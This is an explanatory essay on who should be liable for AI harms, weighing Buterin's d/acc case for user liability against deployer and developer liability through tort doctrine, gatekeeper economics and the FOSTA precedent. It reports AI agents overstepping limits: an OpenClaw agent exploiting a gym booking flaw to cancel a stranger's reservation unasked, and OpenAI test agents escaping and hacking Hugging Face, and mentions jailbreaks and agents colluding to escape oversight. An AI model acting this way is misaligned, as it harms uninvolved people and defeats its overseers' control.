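# Who should be liable for AI harms: users and deployers, or developers?

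## Who can be made to pay when an AI system does harm?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to somebody else. Courts impose it on people and companies, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system is neither. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little or no human supervision, cannot own property, owe anyone a duty or pay damages. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, courts in most jurisdictions therefore have to attribute the agent's acts to a recognised legal person, and if they cannot, the victim bears the loss.

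Lawyers disagree about who should pay when an AI system does harm, and some doubt that existing law can settle the question. Herbosch (2025) says in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars think AI models are too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas of causation, and conclude that tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than broken contracts) cannot deal with them. Herbosch calls this view technological exceptionalism.

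There are three main candidates. The *developer* is the person or company that builds and trains the AI model. The *deployer* is a business that offers a model to others as a service or product. The *user* is the person or organisation that gives the system a task. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, uses the same division, though some bills define "deployer" more broadly. One company can fill all three roles at once. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems got out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had built the models, was running them and had given them their task.

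### The fitness-class case

In a small incident in Australia, the user, the maker of the agent software and the developer of the AI model were three different parties. ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026, though it happened in April. A Melbourne man, whom ABC called Andrew, wanted a place in a popular morning class at his gym and found booking it a chore. He gave the job to OpenClaw, a free open-source program by Peter Steinberger that connects an AI model to a person's email, calendar and other accounts and lets the model act through them. The model was Anthropic's Claude, specifically Opus 4.6 according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a BBC account republished by SigmaLive.

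The agent got Andrew bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent found that the booking system did not check whether people were cancelling their own reservations. It tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to put that person back, but it could not. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he later had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw.

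Nearly all of this rests on Andrew's own account and the messages he showed to ABC. His work involves selling AI products, which made many readers suspicious, and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that no police force or regulator has publicly called the incident an attack. But the case is a useful illustration even if some details turn out to be wrong, because its division of labour is typical of personal AI agents.

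Andrew chose both tasks. The first was an ordinary errand, but the second carried more risk, because a person moves up a queue only when somebody ahead leaves it, and by then Andrew knew that the agent had exceeded the gym's booking limit. He says he did not intend to cancel anyone's place. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, also says he did not explicitly approve the removal.

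He also decided what the agent could access. The Indian Express article *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* explains that OpenClaw works as a personal assistant only if its user gives it access to a great deal of data and many systems. Steinberger's program supplied the tools, and Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that it did so without strong guardrails. The gym's software should also have stopped the agent, but it did not.

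Anthropic trained the model and sold access to it, so it was both developer and deployer. Had Andrew paid a start-up for a ready-made booking assistant built on Claude, the start-up would have been the deployer and Anthropic only the developer. Steinberger's position is less clear, since he gave away a program and neither trained nor sold a model. He told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually refuse to behave like this. If he is right, a developer's training choices can determine whether a model refuses a request like Andrew's or cancels a stranger's booking.

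The person who lost out was at the head of the queue and had no dealings with Andrew, Steinberger or Anthropic. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told this person what had happened.

### What a victim has to prove

Criminal law is of little help here. The Australian offences that cover unauthorised access to data, or changes to it, carry maximum prison sentences of two or ten years, depending on the offence, but IBTimes UK points out that a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the access or change was unauthorised. A victim who sues for money usually has less to prove. Civil courts can apply several rules, whose details vary by country and US state.

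*Negligence* is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused real damage. The American judge Learned Hand put the standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant is careless if it left out a precaution whose burden, B, was smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

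B < P × L

Suppose a safety test costing $50,000 would have removed a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss was $100,000, twice the cost of the test, so skipping it was negligent. The gym member's claim would probably fail at the last step, because courts do not award damages for a lost place in a queue. If the injury were more serious, the argument would be about care, namely whether Andrew should have made the agent ask before it acted, as ASD now advises, and whether Anthropic should have trained the model to refuse.

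In practice, courts consider less than the formula implies. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil, a law professor who helped to design a liability bill in Rhode Island, expects judges in AI cases to check whether a company followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system in the first place.

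The opacity that worries Herbosch's exceptionalists makes it harder for a victim to prove fault, but not always impossible. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the data inside the system.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The victim has to show only that the activity falls under the rule and caused the damage. Courts have traditionally applied it only to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Unless legislators change the law, then,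 most plaintiffs suing developers will have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

Under *product liability*, those who make and sell a product are responsible for injuries caused by its defects. The victim must prove that the product had a defect (a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning) and that the defect caused the injury, but does not need a contract with the maker. Lawyers often call this strict liability, although for design defects many American courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which comes close to proving negligence. There is also an older argument about whether software is a product.

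*Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong that someone else commits while acting on one's behalf. If a delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist on the job, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer without proving that the employer was at fault. The cyclist must still prove the driver's wrong, the employment and the connection between the two. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent as employee and its user as employer, because it requires a wrong by a legal person, and the agent is not one. It is also not obvious whose agent it is. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent that its developer has configured, out of the user's sight, to favour retailers who share their revenue, so the agent partly serves someone other than the user who instructed it.

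When a court finds more than one party responsible for the same harm, *joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them. That party may then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the loss is $100,000, and the court puts 80 per cent of the fault on a user with no money and 20 per cent on the developer. Under joint and several liability the developer pays the full $100,000, whereas if each party owed only its own share, the victim would get $20,000. The victim must still prove a case against each defendant; the rule only shifts the risk that one of them cannot pay from the victim to the other defendants. Many American states have restricted the rule.

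A *superseding cause* is a later act, often a crime, that breaks the legal link between an earlier act and the harm. A developer whose model helped a fraudster might use this as a defense, conceding that the model was carelessly designed but arguing that the fraudster alone is responsible for the fraud. The victim then has to persuade the court that this kind of misuse was foreseeable and was part of what made the design careless.

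### What liability is for

The first purpose of liability is to compensate victims by putting them, as far as money can, where they would have been without the injury. The second is to deter harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to look for risks and reduce them before it releases a product. Compensation and deterrence don't always go together. A fund paid for out of general taxation would compensate victims but deter nobody, while a large award against someone without assets gives the victim nothing.

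The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects deterrence. Under negligence, a company that has taken every precaution a court would look for pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents, so it keeps spending on safety until another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. It also has a reason to consider whether the product is worth releasing at all, which Weil expects courts not to consider under negligence.

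Governments can also set rules before anything goes wrong, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it requires approval for a new drug. Such rules can prevent injuries, while damages only compensate for them afterwards. But officials must first decide how dangerous a technology is and how much caution is justified, and experts disagree about both for AI. Weil argues that liability can work without that agreement, because the damages a company pays rise with the harm its systems actually do, and the company knows more than a regulator would about how to reduce that harm.

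Weil was answering Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, who thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms around AI are still forming, and who doubts that judges and state governments have the technical expertise to apply it consistently. Weil's reply is persuasive for strict liability, where the court does not have to decide what good practice would have been. It is weaker for negligence, where a judge or jury must decide what reasonable care looks like and the experts would continue their disagreement in court. If Calo is right that courts will apply negligence, Frazier's concern remains.

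### Customers and third parties

Harm to a customer and harm to a stranger raise different problems. A customer has a contract with the seller, which may specify who bears which losses. If an AI service deletes its customers' files, they can also demand their money back or move to a competitor. These options are imperfect, particularly when the damage is hard to notice or switching is expensive, but they give the seller some reason to be careful even if nobody sues.

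The stranger at the head of the gym's waiting list had no such power over Anthropic or Andrew. Weil describes this as a standard market failure: those who make, sell and use AI keep the benefits but impose part of the cost on people who never agreed to bear it, and without outside pressure they will spend too little on protecting those people. Some cases fall in between, such as the lawsuits Axios reports by patients against health insurers over claims that AI systems improperly denied them care. A patient has a contract with the insurer but ordinarily none with the company that supplied the software.

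The dispute over whether users or developers should be liable is mainly about third parties. A contract can settle many questions of liability between Andrew and Anthropic, but it cannot take away the rights of someone who didn't sign it.

### The idea behind d/acc

One influential case for putting the burden on users comes from outside law. Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism" in late 2023, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recounts. In it he proposed *d/acc*, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and choosing ones that do not give central authorities more power. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and tools that let the public check claims online. Buterin connects the two aims by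 arguing that free and decentralized societies do well when defence is easy, but tend towards constant conflict and then rule by the strongest when it is hard. He does not think a central protector would solve this, because the centre is often a source of risk itself.

Critics concerned with AI safety objected that building defences takes decades and that dangerous AI might arrive in a few years. In his follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin asks what regulation he could support if they were right. His first answer is liability, which he would place as close to the user as possible, partly because he worries about what companies would do to their customers if the companies were liable instead. He concedes that many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he does not rule out claims against deployers and developers.

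When an AI system injures a stranger, should only the user pay, or should the deployer and the developer also have to pay, and for which kinds of harm?

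## Why does d/acc want liability to fall on users?

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that companies pursuing profit will not automatically build the right technologies. When he discussed liability in his 2025 essay, he was still mainly interested in what companies build, and he said little about compensating victims. He asked whom the law should hold liable to make AI safer without making a few companies more powerful.

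Buterin gives one reason for using liability at all and three for placing it on users. All four depend at least partly on factual claims, so evidence could show any of them to be wrong.

### A rule that does not depend on today's technology

Buterin thinks most regulation is "overfitted" because lawmakers write it around current technology, and it stops working when the technology changes. He criticises California's SB 1047 for this. The bill selected models by training cost, and shortly afterwards DeepSeek trained a strong one for $6 million. Liability needs no such threshold, because a victim can sue over any damage of a kind the law recognises, whether it was caused with a chatbot or with a tool that hasn't been invented yet.

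Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but he objects to people on the "technolibertarian right" who treat liability as a reason not to regulate. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who asked whom people trust to pass new AI laws or work out how current ones apply. Marcus's objection does not apply to Buterin, who presents liability as a form of regulation and would go further if it proved too weak. Cuban's question is a stronger challenge, because someone still has to apply a general rule. The creator of OpenClaw already fits none of the three roles of user, deployer and developer. If legislators had to redefine those roles every few years, liability would be little better than a cost threshold.

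### What the user controls

The second reason is that "the user decides exactly how the AI is used", while the link between how a company builds a model and what people do with it is often unclear. The same model can write letters for a landlord or a fraudster, and its developer may not know which of them is using it, while the fraudster knows the letters are for fraud. Buterin therefore calls user liability the most "incentive-compatible" option, meaning that the person who makes the decision also bears the consequences.

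It is too strong to say that users decide "exactly" how an AI is used. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's booking without his explicit approval, and OpenAI knew even less about what its agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that the company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI was the user in that case, but it had not decided how the agents would carry out their task.

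One can still defend the weaker claim that users usually have more control than anyone else over whether to run a system, what task to give it and which accounts it can access. Even this would be false for a type of harm that depended more on which model was used than on who used it. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same risky instructions. If some models refused and others did the damage, the developers' decisions would explain much of the difference.

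### Pressure towards tools

Making users pay for harm their AI causes gives them a reason to want AI that does only what they ask, and gives developers a commercial reason to build it. Buterin welcomes this because he wants companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", machines that a person wears and steers, rather than "self-sustaining intelligent life". He argues that an AI that regularly checks what its user wants would not cause a catastrophe unless the user wanted one, and that a self-directed AI carries the greatest risk of going rogue.

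He has since put the same view to developers directly. *Vitalik Buterin Urges AI Labs to Cap Autonomy at 1 Minute* (Blockchain.News, 2025) reports his advice that any new AI lab should commit in its charter to building tools that augment people, and should not build systems that act on their own for more than a minute. In February 2026, he told the developer of an AI agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

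Whether liability would push the market this way depends on whether users would face negligence or strict liability, which Buterin doesn't specify. Under negligence, a business that bought an erratic agent and took the usual precautions would owe nothing when the agent did something unexpected, so it would have little reason to pay extra for a more controllable one. Strict liability would create much stronger pressure, but Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers. Courts would have no clearer reason to impose it on ordinary users.

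A company may accept some legal risk to save wages with an agent that works unattended all night. Porcaro expects more incidents like OpenAI's because companies and governments keep experimenting with long-running agents. Their experiments are only weak evidence against the d/acc argument, since few of them can be sure today what they would owe. If businesses kept buying ever more autonomous systems in a country where users clearly had to pay for any harm their agents caused, that would be stronger evidence that liability doesn't have the intended effect.

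### What companies do to protect themselves

The fourth reason is that developer liability has side effects. A company that has to pay for what strangers do with its model will want to know who they are, watch what they type, turn away the risky ones and keep the model on its own servers. Buterin fears this could lead to closed source, surveillance, bank-style identity checks, quiet cooperation between states and companies to restrict people, and the exclusion of large regions of the world. He thinks liability close to the point of use carries the least risk of these outcomes.

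This worry has become more prominent in Buterin's comments on AI. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports an October 2026 post in which he warned of a society where credentials and nationality decide whether someone is a second-, third- or fourth-class citizen in access to models. He added that discriminating between uses is much less serious than between users.

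Exclusion has causes other than liability. In mid-2026, Zvi wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the United States had an "ad hoc licensing regime" under which more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Anthropic's Mythos model while the public was still waiting for other leading models. Confirming Buterin's prediction would require evidence that companies restrict access more when their own liability rises and less when users' liability rises.

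User liability may also put some pressure on deployers to collect information about their users. A victim has to identify a user before suing them, and for a hosted model the deployer is often the only one with the records. To make user liability work, courts or legislators might well require deployers to check identities and keep logs. If deployers then collected as much information as they would if they were liable themselves, much of the privacy argument for user liability would disappear.

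### Users who cannot pay

Buterin would hold users liable first, but not only users. He accepts what he calls the classic argument against user-only liability, which is that a user may be anonymous or not have much money, leaving nobody able to pay for a catastrophe. News reports tend to simplify the proposal. CryptoRank, for instance, describes it as regulation that makes AI users liable for their actions.

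He replies that people overstate this argument. Some users are too small to sue, but the *average customer* of an AI developer is not. Developers want to keep that customer, so they would build products that assure customers they will not face a high risk of liability.

Suppose an AI product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million loss for which its user must pay. The expected cost is $500 a year. A safer product, with a 1 in 100,000 chance, cuts that to $50, so a business that can afford the damages should be willing to pay up to $450 a year more for it. A user with only $2,000 to lose would pay just 18 cents more, because the expected cost falls from 20 cents to 2 cents. If most of the developer's revenue comes from customers like the business, the developer has a reason to build the safer product, and if it sells the same product to everyone, the poor user gets it too.

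The reply works best for accidents that could happen to any customer, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or sending money to the wrong account. It is weaker where the dangerous users want something different from the average customer. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in transferring money, but it has no reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the bank will never be liable for the stranger's attack. A developer could also sell a carefully restricted version to businesses and a less restricted one to everybody else, and then the businesses' caution would not protect anyone outside them.

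A developer could also assure its customers without making its product safer, by promising to pay any damages they owe. That would return the liability to the developer by contract, but only for the customers who got the promise. One could test how far the reply holds by checking whether business customers choose models by their liability risk, and whether the resulting improvements reach the versions that everyone else uses.

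Buterin still calls the objection valid after replying to it, and concludes that the law must give somebody with resources a reason to take enough care. He says deployers and developers are the obvious candidates because they are easy to reach and still have "a lot of influence" over how safe a model is. This qualifies his argument about control. He can consistently hold that the user's decision is usually more closely connected to the harm than building the model is, but not that building the model has no clear bearing on it.

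### Deployers, developers and a tax on control

Buterin says deployer liability "seems reasonable." The common objection is that an open-source model may have no deployer, because people can download it and run it themselves. He answers that the most powerful models will probably be closed, and that if they turn out to be open, deployer liability will not be very useful but will not do much harm.

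The evidence so far supports him on the first point, at least for hacking. iProUP reports that in a July 2026 joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cyber skills, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. But iProUP also says that Moonshot deliberately cut back K3's offensive abilities in training, so the gap may partly reflect that choice rather than a limit on what open models can do.

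Some people outside d/acc also support holding deployers liable. In *AI and Liability*, Willison (2026) quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that Google is liable for errors in its AI search overviews. Schneier and Sanders argue that a company that would be liable for summaries by human writers should be liable for summaries by AI. They use "deploys" more broadly than Buterin does, since their sense would include a firm that merely uses someone else's AI in its own work. Porcaro suggests making the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable for harm from advanced models, whether or not either was careless. That would give victims a defendant with money, but it would also give the host a strong reason to screen its users.

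Buterin says that developer liability has the same problem with open models as deployer liability and that the same answer applies, but half of that answer does not apply to developers. Deployer liability does little harm to open models because they may have no deployer to hold liable. They always have a developer, though, and one who had to pay for every later use might stop releasing models. He also mentions a "speed-bump", which is that anyone who wants an open model to do what its developer disallowed must first fine-tune it (train it further). Elsewhere he does not seem to consider this much of an obstacle. According to MEXC, he calls built-in refusals fragile because users can get round them with fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and he fears that relying on them will lead to a ban on open-source AI.

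He suggests a general principle that avoids some of this difficulty, which is that the law should put a "tax" on control. People who build things they control would have to use part of that control, say 20 per cent, for public purposes. People who build things they don't control would have no such duty. He had been thinking along these lines for years. National Magazine's *Liability with no control* discusses an earlier article in which he argued that control over users' data and digital possessions was turning from an asset into a liability for technology companies.

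Suppose a criminal uses two equally capable models, each from a different company, to break into a hospital's records. One company hosts its model, so it can look for signs of an attack, block requests and close the account. The tax would oblige it to use some of those powers to protect the hospital. The other company published its model a year ago, and the criminal runs a copy at home. That company cannot see or stop the attack, so it would owe nothing for failing to stop it. The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration, and Buterin does not explain how a court would measure control or turn it into damages.

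Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability should not depend on openness. He says special treatment for open-source developers revives charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits because they did good. In his view, generosity to the public does not excuse carelessness. Buterin would spare developers because they lack control after release, not because they are generous. Choi's objection still applies if the developer was careless before release, when it did have control.

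The tax also gives companies a reason to give up control. Supporters of d/acc may welcome this, because it favours open models over a few powerful hosts. It is less attractive when a model is dangerous, because publishing the model would lower the developer's legal risk while leaving nobody able to withdraw it. A host that has to use its control to protect outsiders will do so partly by monitoring its users, which is one of the results Buterin wanted to avoid.

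### Militaries and borrowed time

Making users, deployers or developers liable does not solve the problem of what Buterin calls "above-the-law" actors, who worry him most. He thinks that if a superintelligent AI ever causes a global disaster, the people responsible will most likely be in a military. He says militaries have been willing to do frightening things in biology, and that they make mistakes. By default, a government's safety rules exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them.

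He also regards liability as a temporary measure, along with the "pause button" for industrial-scale AI hardware that he would consider if liability proved too weak. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. By then a dangerous user may not need a deployer, and may be too poor or anonymous for lawsuits to reach. Liability is meant to allow time for better defences and encourage people to adopt them, for example by also making owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment. He cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way of encouraging defences against misinformation.

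Even so, Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, because ordinary freedom lets "the little guy" innovate without fear of being sued. That warning also applies to user liability, his own first choice. A large company can insure itself against what its AI might do, but a student or a two-person start-up often cannot, and they would be among the first to face a claim.

### His position since 2025

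Buterin has published no known revision of the liability proposal since January 2025, although he has continued to write about AI. *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi* reports that in September 2026 he suggested using anti-collusion methods from blockchain governance to stop groups of AI agents from jointly escaping human oversight. The measures include using different models, limiting communication between them and giving separate monitors the power to intervene.

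In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead of their rivals and use the lead to make their AI safe before releasing it. He objects that every company thinks it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists his alternatives, which do not include liability. They are wider access to defensive tools and splitting a model's parameters between jurisdictions so that no single organisation holds all of them.

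In October 2026, according to iProUP, he backed Moonshot's decision to leave advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model, on the grounds that the world needs time to repair old software before the most powerful attacks arrive. He was praising a voluntary choice and did not call for a legal duty. But his praise makes sense only if a developer can decide before release some of what users will later be able to do. That is a form of control even when the developer gives the model away, so a legal system that taxed control could tax this too.

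## Would liability on developers create gatekeepers and close off open models?

Buterin argues for putting liability on users partly because he predicts that companies liable for what their customers do would screen them and keep their models closed. Such companies would be acting as *gatekeepers*, parties that can prevent someone else's wrong by refusing to supply or serve them. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongs that others commit and gain most from. Its examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

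### The arithmetic of refusing a customer

Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability worthwhile only if punishing wrongdoers does not deter them enough and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. A company that hosts an AI model can sometimes do this, for example when one account asks for thousands of fake bank emails. It is much less able to do so if the request looks innocent or if a competitor's model would do the same job.

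Even a capable gatekeeper has different interests from its customers. Suppose a deployer earns $20 a year from each of 1,000 customers. One of them will use the service to commit a $30,000 fraud, but the deployer cannot tell which. If the deployer has to pay for the fraud, its expected liability is $30 per customer, so it loses $10 on each and would do better to close the service. But if the service is worth $2,000 to each honest customer, closing it destroys almost $2 million in value to prevent a $30,000 loss. A user who faced the same $30 expected liability would keep using the service, because they would also receive the $2,000 benefit.

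The deployer could instead raise its price to $31, which honest customers would still gladly pay. That is harder for a free service, and the increase may deter the fraudster least. The deployer could also spend $5 per customer on identity checks. If these kept the fraudster out, it would still earn about $15 from each of the others. Checks are therefore often better for the company than closure, which makes Buterin's fear of surveillance more plausible than his fear that whole groups of people will lose access.

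These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a deployer that ran the $5 check would owe nothing for a fraud that slipped through if a court would consider the check reasonable care, so it would have no reason to turn honest people away. But the deployer has to be able to predict what the court will consider reasonable, and a nervous company may do far more than the law requires.

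### What websites did after FOSTA

An American law on sex trafficking shows how online companies react when they face new liability for what their users do. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has generally protected websites from lawsuits over what other people post on them. In April 2018, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, removed that protection for sites that knowingly assist, support or facilitate sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 25 years in prison in aggravated cases.

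Companies began to withdraw services before the president signed FOSTA. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* reports that Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, explaining that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not put its other services at risk. Cloudflare, which supplies infrastructure to other websites, dropped Switter, a social network for sex workers. Its general counsel called FOSTA "a very bad law" and said the company was still trying to work out how the authorities would apply it.

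Some sites did the opposite. Two replacements for Backpage, formerly the largest site for sex advertisements, opened in Poland with a notice that no operator reviewed or screened their content. If liability depends on what a company knows, the company may try to know less, and an AI deployer might stop reading its logs.

Companies gave up lawful customers because they feared what courts might do, even though the law was hardly enforced. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, found that prosecutors had brought only one case for the aggravated form of the new crime. The one person who had sought damages under the same part of the law got nothing. Prosecutors had little need for the new law because they had succeeded with older ones on racketeering and money laundering.

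It is harder to tell whether the law reduced trafficking. Federal authorities used older laws to seize Backpage five days before FOSTA took effect, and GAO says nobody can separate the effects of the two events. Together, the seizure and the law pushed many sites overseas, split the market among smaller competitors and made it harder for investigators to gather evidence.

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 American cities before and after Craigslist and Backpage stopped carrying sex advertisements. They tested whether cities that had relied heavily on the two sites changed more than the rest, and found no effect on recorded trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, advertising on other sites had grown by nearly as much as the closures had removed, and roughly 75 per cent of the growth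 went to offshore sites outside American jurisdiction. Kraakman's condition about alternative suppliers did not hold, because advertisers shut out of Craigslist could use other sites.

Sex workers report more damage. In a 2018 online survey by the advocacy group COYOTE-RI, which Brookings cites, 92 per cent said they had screened clients for safety before FOSTA and 63 per cent said they could do so afterwards. CUNY SPH's *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024) describes another survey, in which non-white, gender-expansive and disabled sex workers were more likely than others to lose income and safety after platforms removed them. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot confirm their sample represents all American sex workers. These reports don't contradict the comparison of cities, because harm to a small group,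 particularly one that avoids the police, can easily go unnoticed in a city's total figures for rape and murder.

There is also some evidence of a benefit. In an unpublished conference draft, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that prices for the youngest group on an escort review site rose by 7 to 17 per cent relative to older groups. They concluded that traffickers were finding it harder to sell minors. But the site does not list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to guess which entries might involve minors. Prices could also have risen because sellers faced greater risks.

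FOSTA probably had a stronger effect on websites than an ordinary negligence rule would have on AI companies. It threatened website owners with prison, and lawyers could not agree on what its main terms meant. Craigslist could also close one section and keep its business, whereas a company that sells access to a model cannot close its only product and is more likely to block certain topics, features or groups of users. FOSTA is more useful for predicting where excluded users go. A fraudster turned away by one AI company will try another, so screening will prevent the fraud only if the remaining models are much less useful for committing it.

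### Screening by AI companies so far

AI companies have already introduced some of the checks Buterin fears. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Three weeks later the company announced it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and might ask some people for identity documents. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, faced similar lawsuits. In October 2025 it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots and introduce age checks.

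The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but both companies also had to answer an inquiry into chatbots and children that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened in September 2025. Holding users liable would not have been an alternative in these cases, because the user was the person harmed.

OpenAI's checks on its business and technical customers seem to have little to do with lawsuits. In April 2025 it began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models in their own software, and said that a small minority of customers were breaking its rules. In February 2026, as part of its own safety policy, it introduced identity checks for people who wanted fewer restrictions on cyber-security work. If Zvi is right, the US government was partly responsible for the limits on Anthropic's Mythos model in mid-2026.

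So companies become gatekeepers even when they aren't liable for their users' crimes. They do it to protect their reputations, satisfy officials and follow their own safety policies, and they would still have those reasons if liability fell only on users. User liability would also require somebody to identify the user. Developer liability would probably increase screening, as the age checks suggest, but Buterin's proposal would not end it.

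### Models that anyone can download

The arithmetic is less favourable for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from each copy, so any expected liability exceeds the direct revenue from that copy, and it cannot add an identity check to a copy someone has already downloaded. Suppose people download a model a million times, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 million loss. Making the developer pay for every such loss would add an expected $5 million to the cost of publishing, which the developer could avoid by not publishing.

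In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, accepts that once an open model's trained parameters are public, its developer cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use them or keep the safeguards in place. He would still hold the developer partly responsible. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudster who builds a website with its code, but it is responsible for how it handles a report of a security flaw. Similarly, he would make a model's developer responsible for testing and for the decision to release, businesses responsible for the permissions they give the model in their products, and users responsible for deliberate misuse.

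A negligence rule could follow this division, because a court would examine what the developer did while it still had control. But it would treat open and hosted models differently. A host can often fix a danger it discovers after launch, while a developer that publishes its model has to address dangers before release. For an open model, the probability of harm in Hand's formula also includes what anyone might do with any copy for years. Reasonable care would therefore require more testing before an open release, which a large laboratory could afford more easily than a university group could.

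The threat to open models looks smaller if Weil is right that judges will check only whether a company followed good safety practices. A careful developer could then publish with some confidence, because it could point to its tests and to anything dangerous it had left out of the training data, as Moonshot did with advanced hacking skills. Strict liability for all later misuse would allow no such defence, so it is the version of developer liability most likely to close off open models. Few of the arguments for making careless developers pay depend on it.

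Buterin is less worried about open models escaping deployer liability because he expects the most powerful models to be closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models were only about four months behind closed ones. Both could be right. Closed models may always be ahead, but an open model may be able to do in May what the best closed model could do in January. Screening by the leading companies would then keep a dangerous ability from the public for a few months at most. Kimi K3's test results suggested that the gap may be wider for particular skills such as hacking.

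A short lag also makes deterring publication more harmful, because people would lose free access to models that are nearly as good as the best. But an American court would find it hard to collect damages from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. If liability led American companies to stop publishing, Chinese ones might continue, and users could download their models, much as advertisers moved to foreign websites after 2018. For this reason, the Drupal founder would allow a government to block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would not merely shift access to another country.

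### The investors' case

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, goes further than Buterin. It invests in AI start-ups, which would be worth more if they owed less for injuries. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* acknowledges an interest but describes it differently, saying that the firm's funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products turned the public against AI. That gives the firm a reason to avoid scandals large enough to damage the whole market, but a much weaker reason to want start-ups to pay for injuries that few people hear about.

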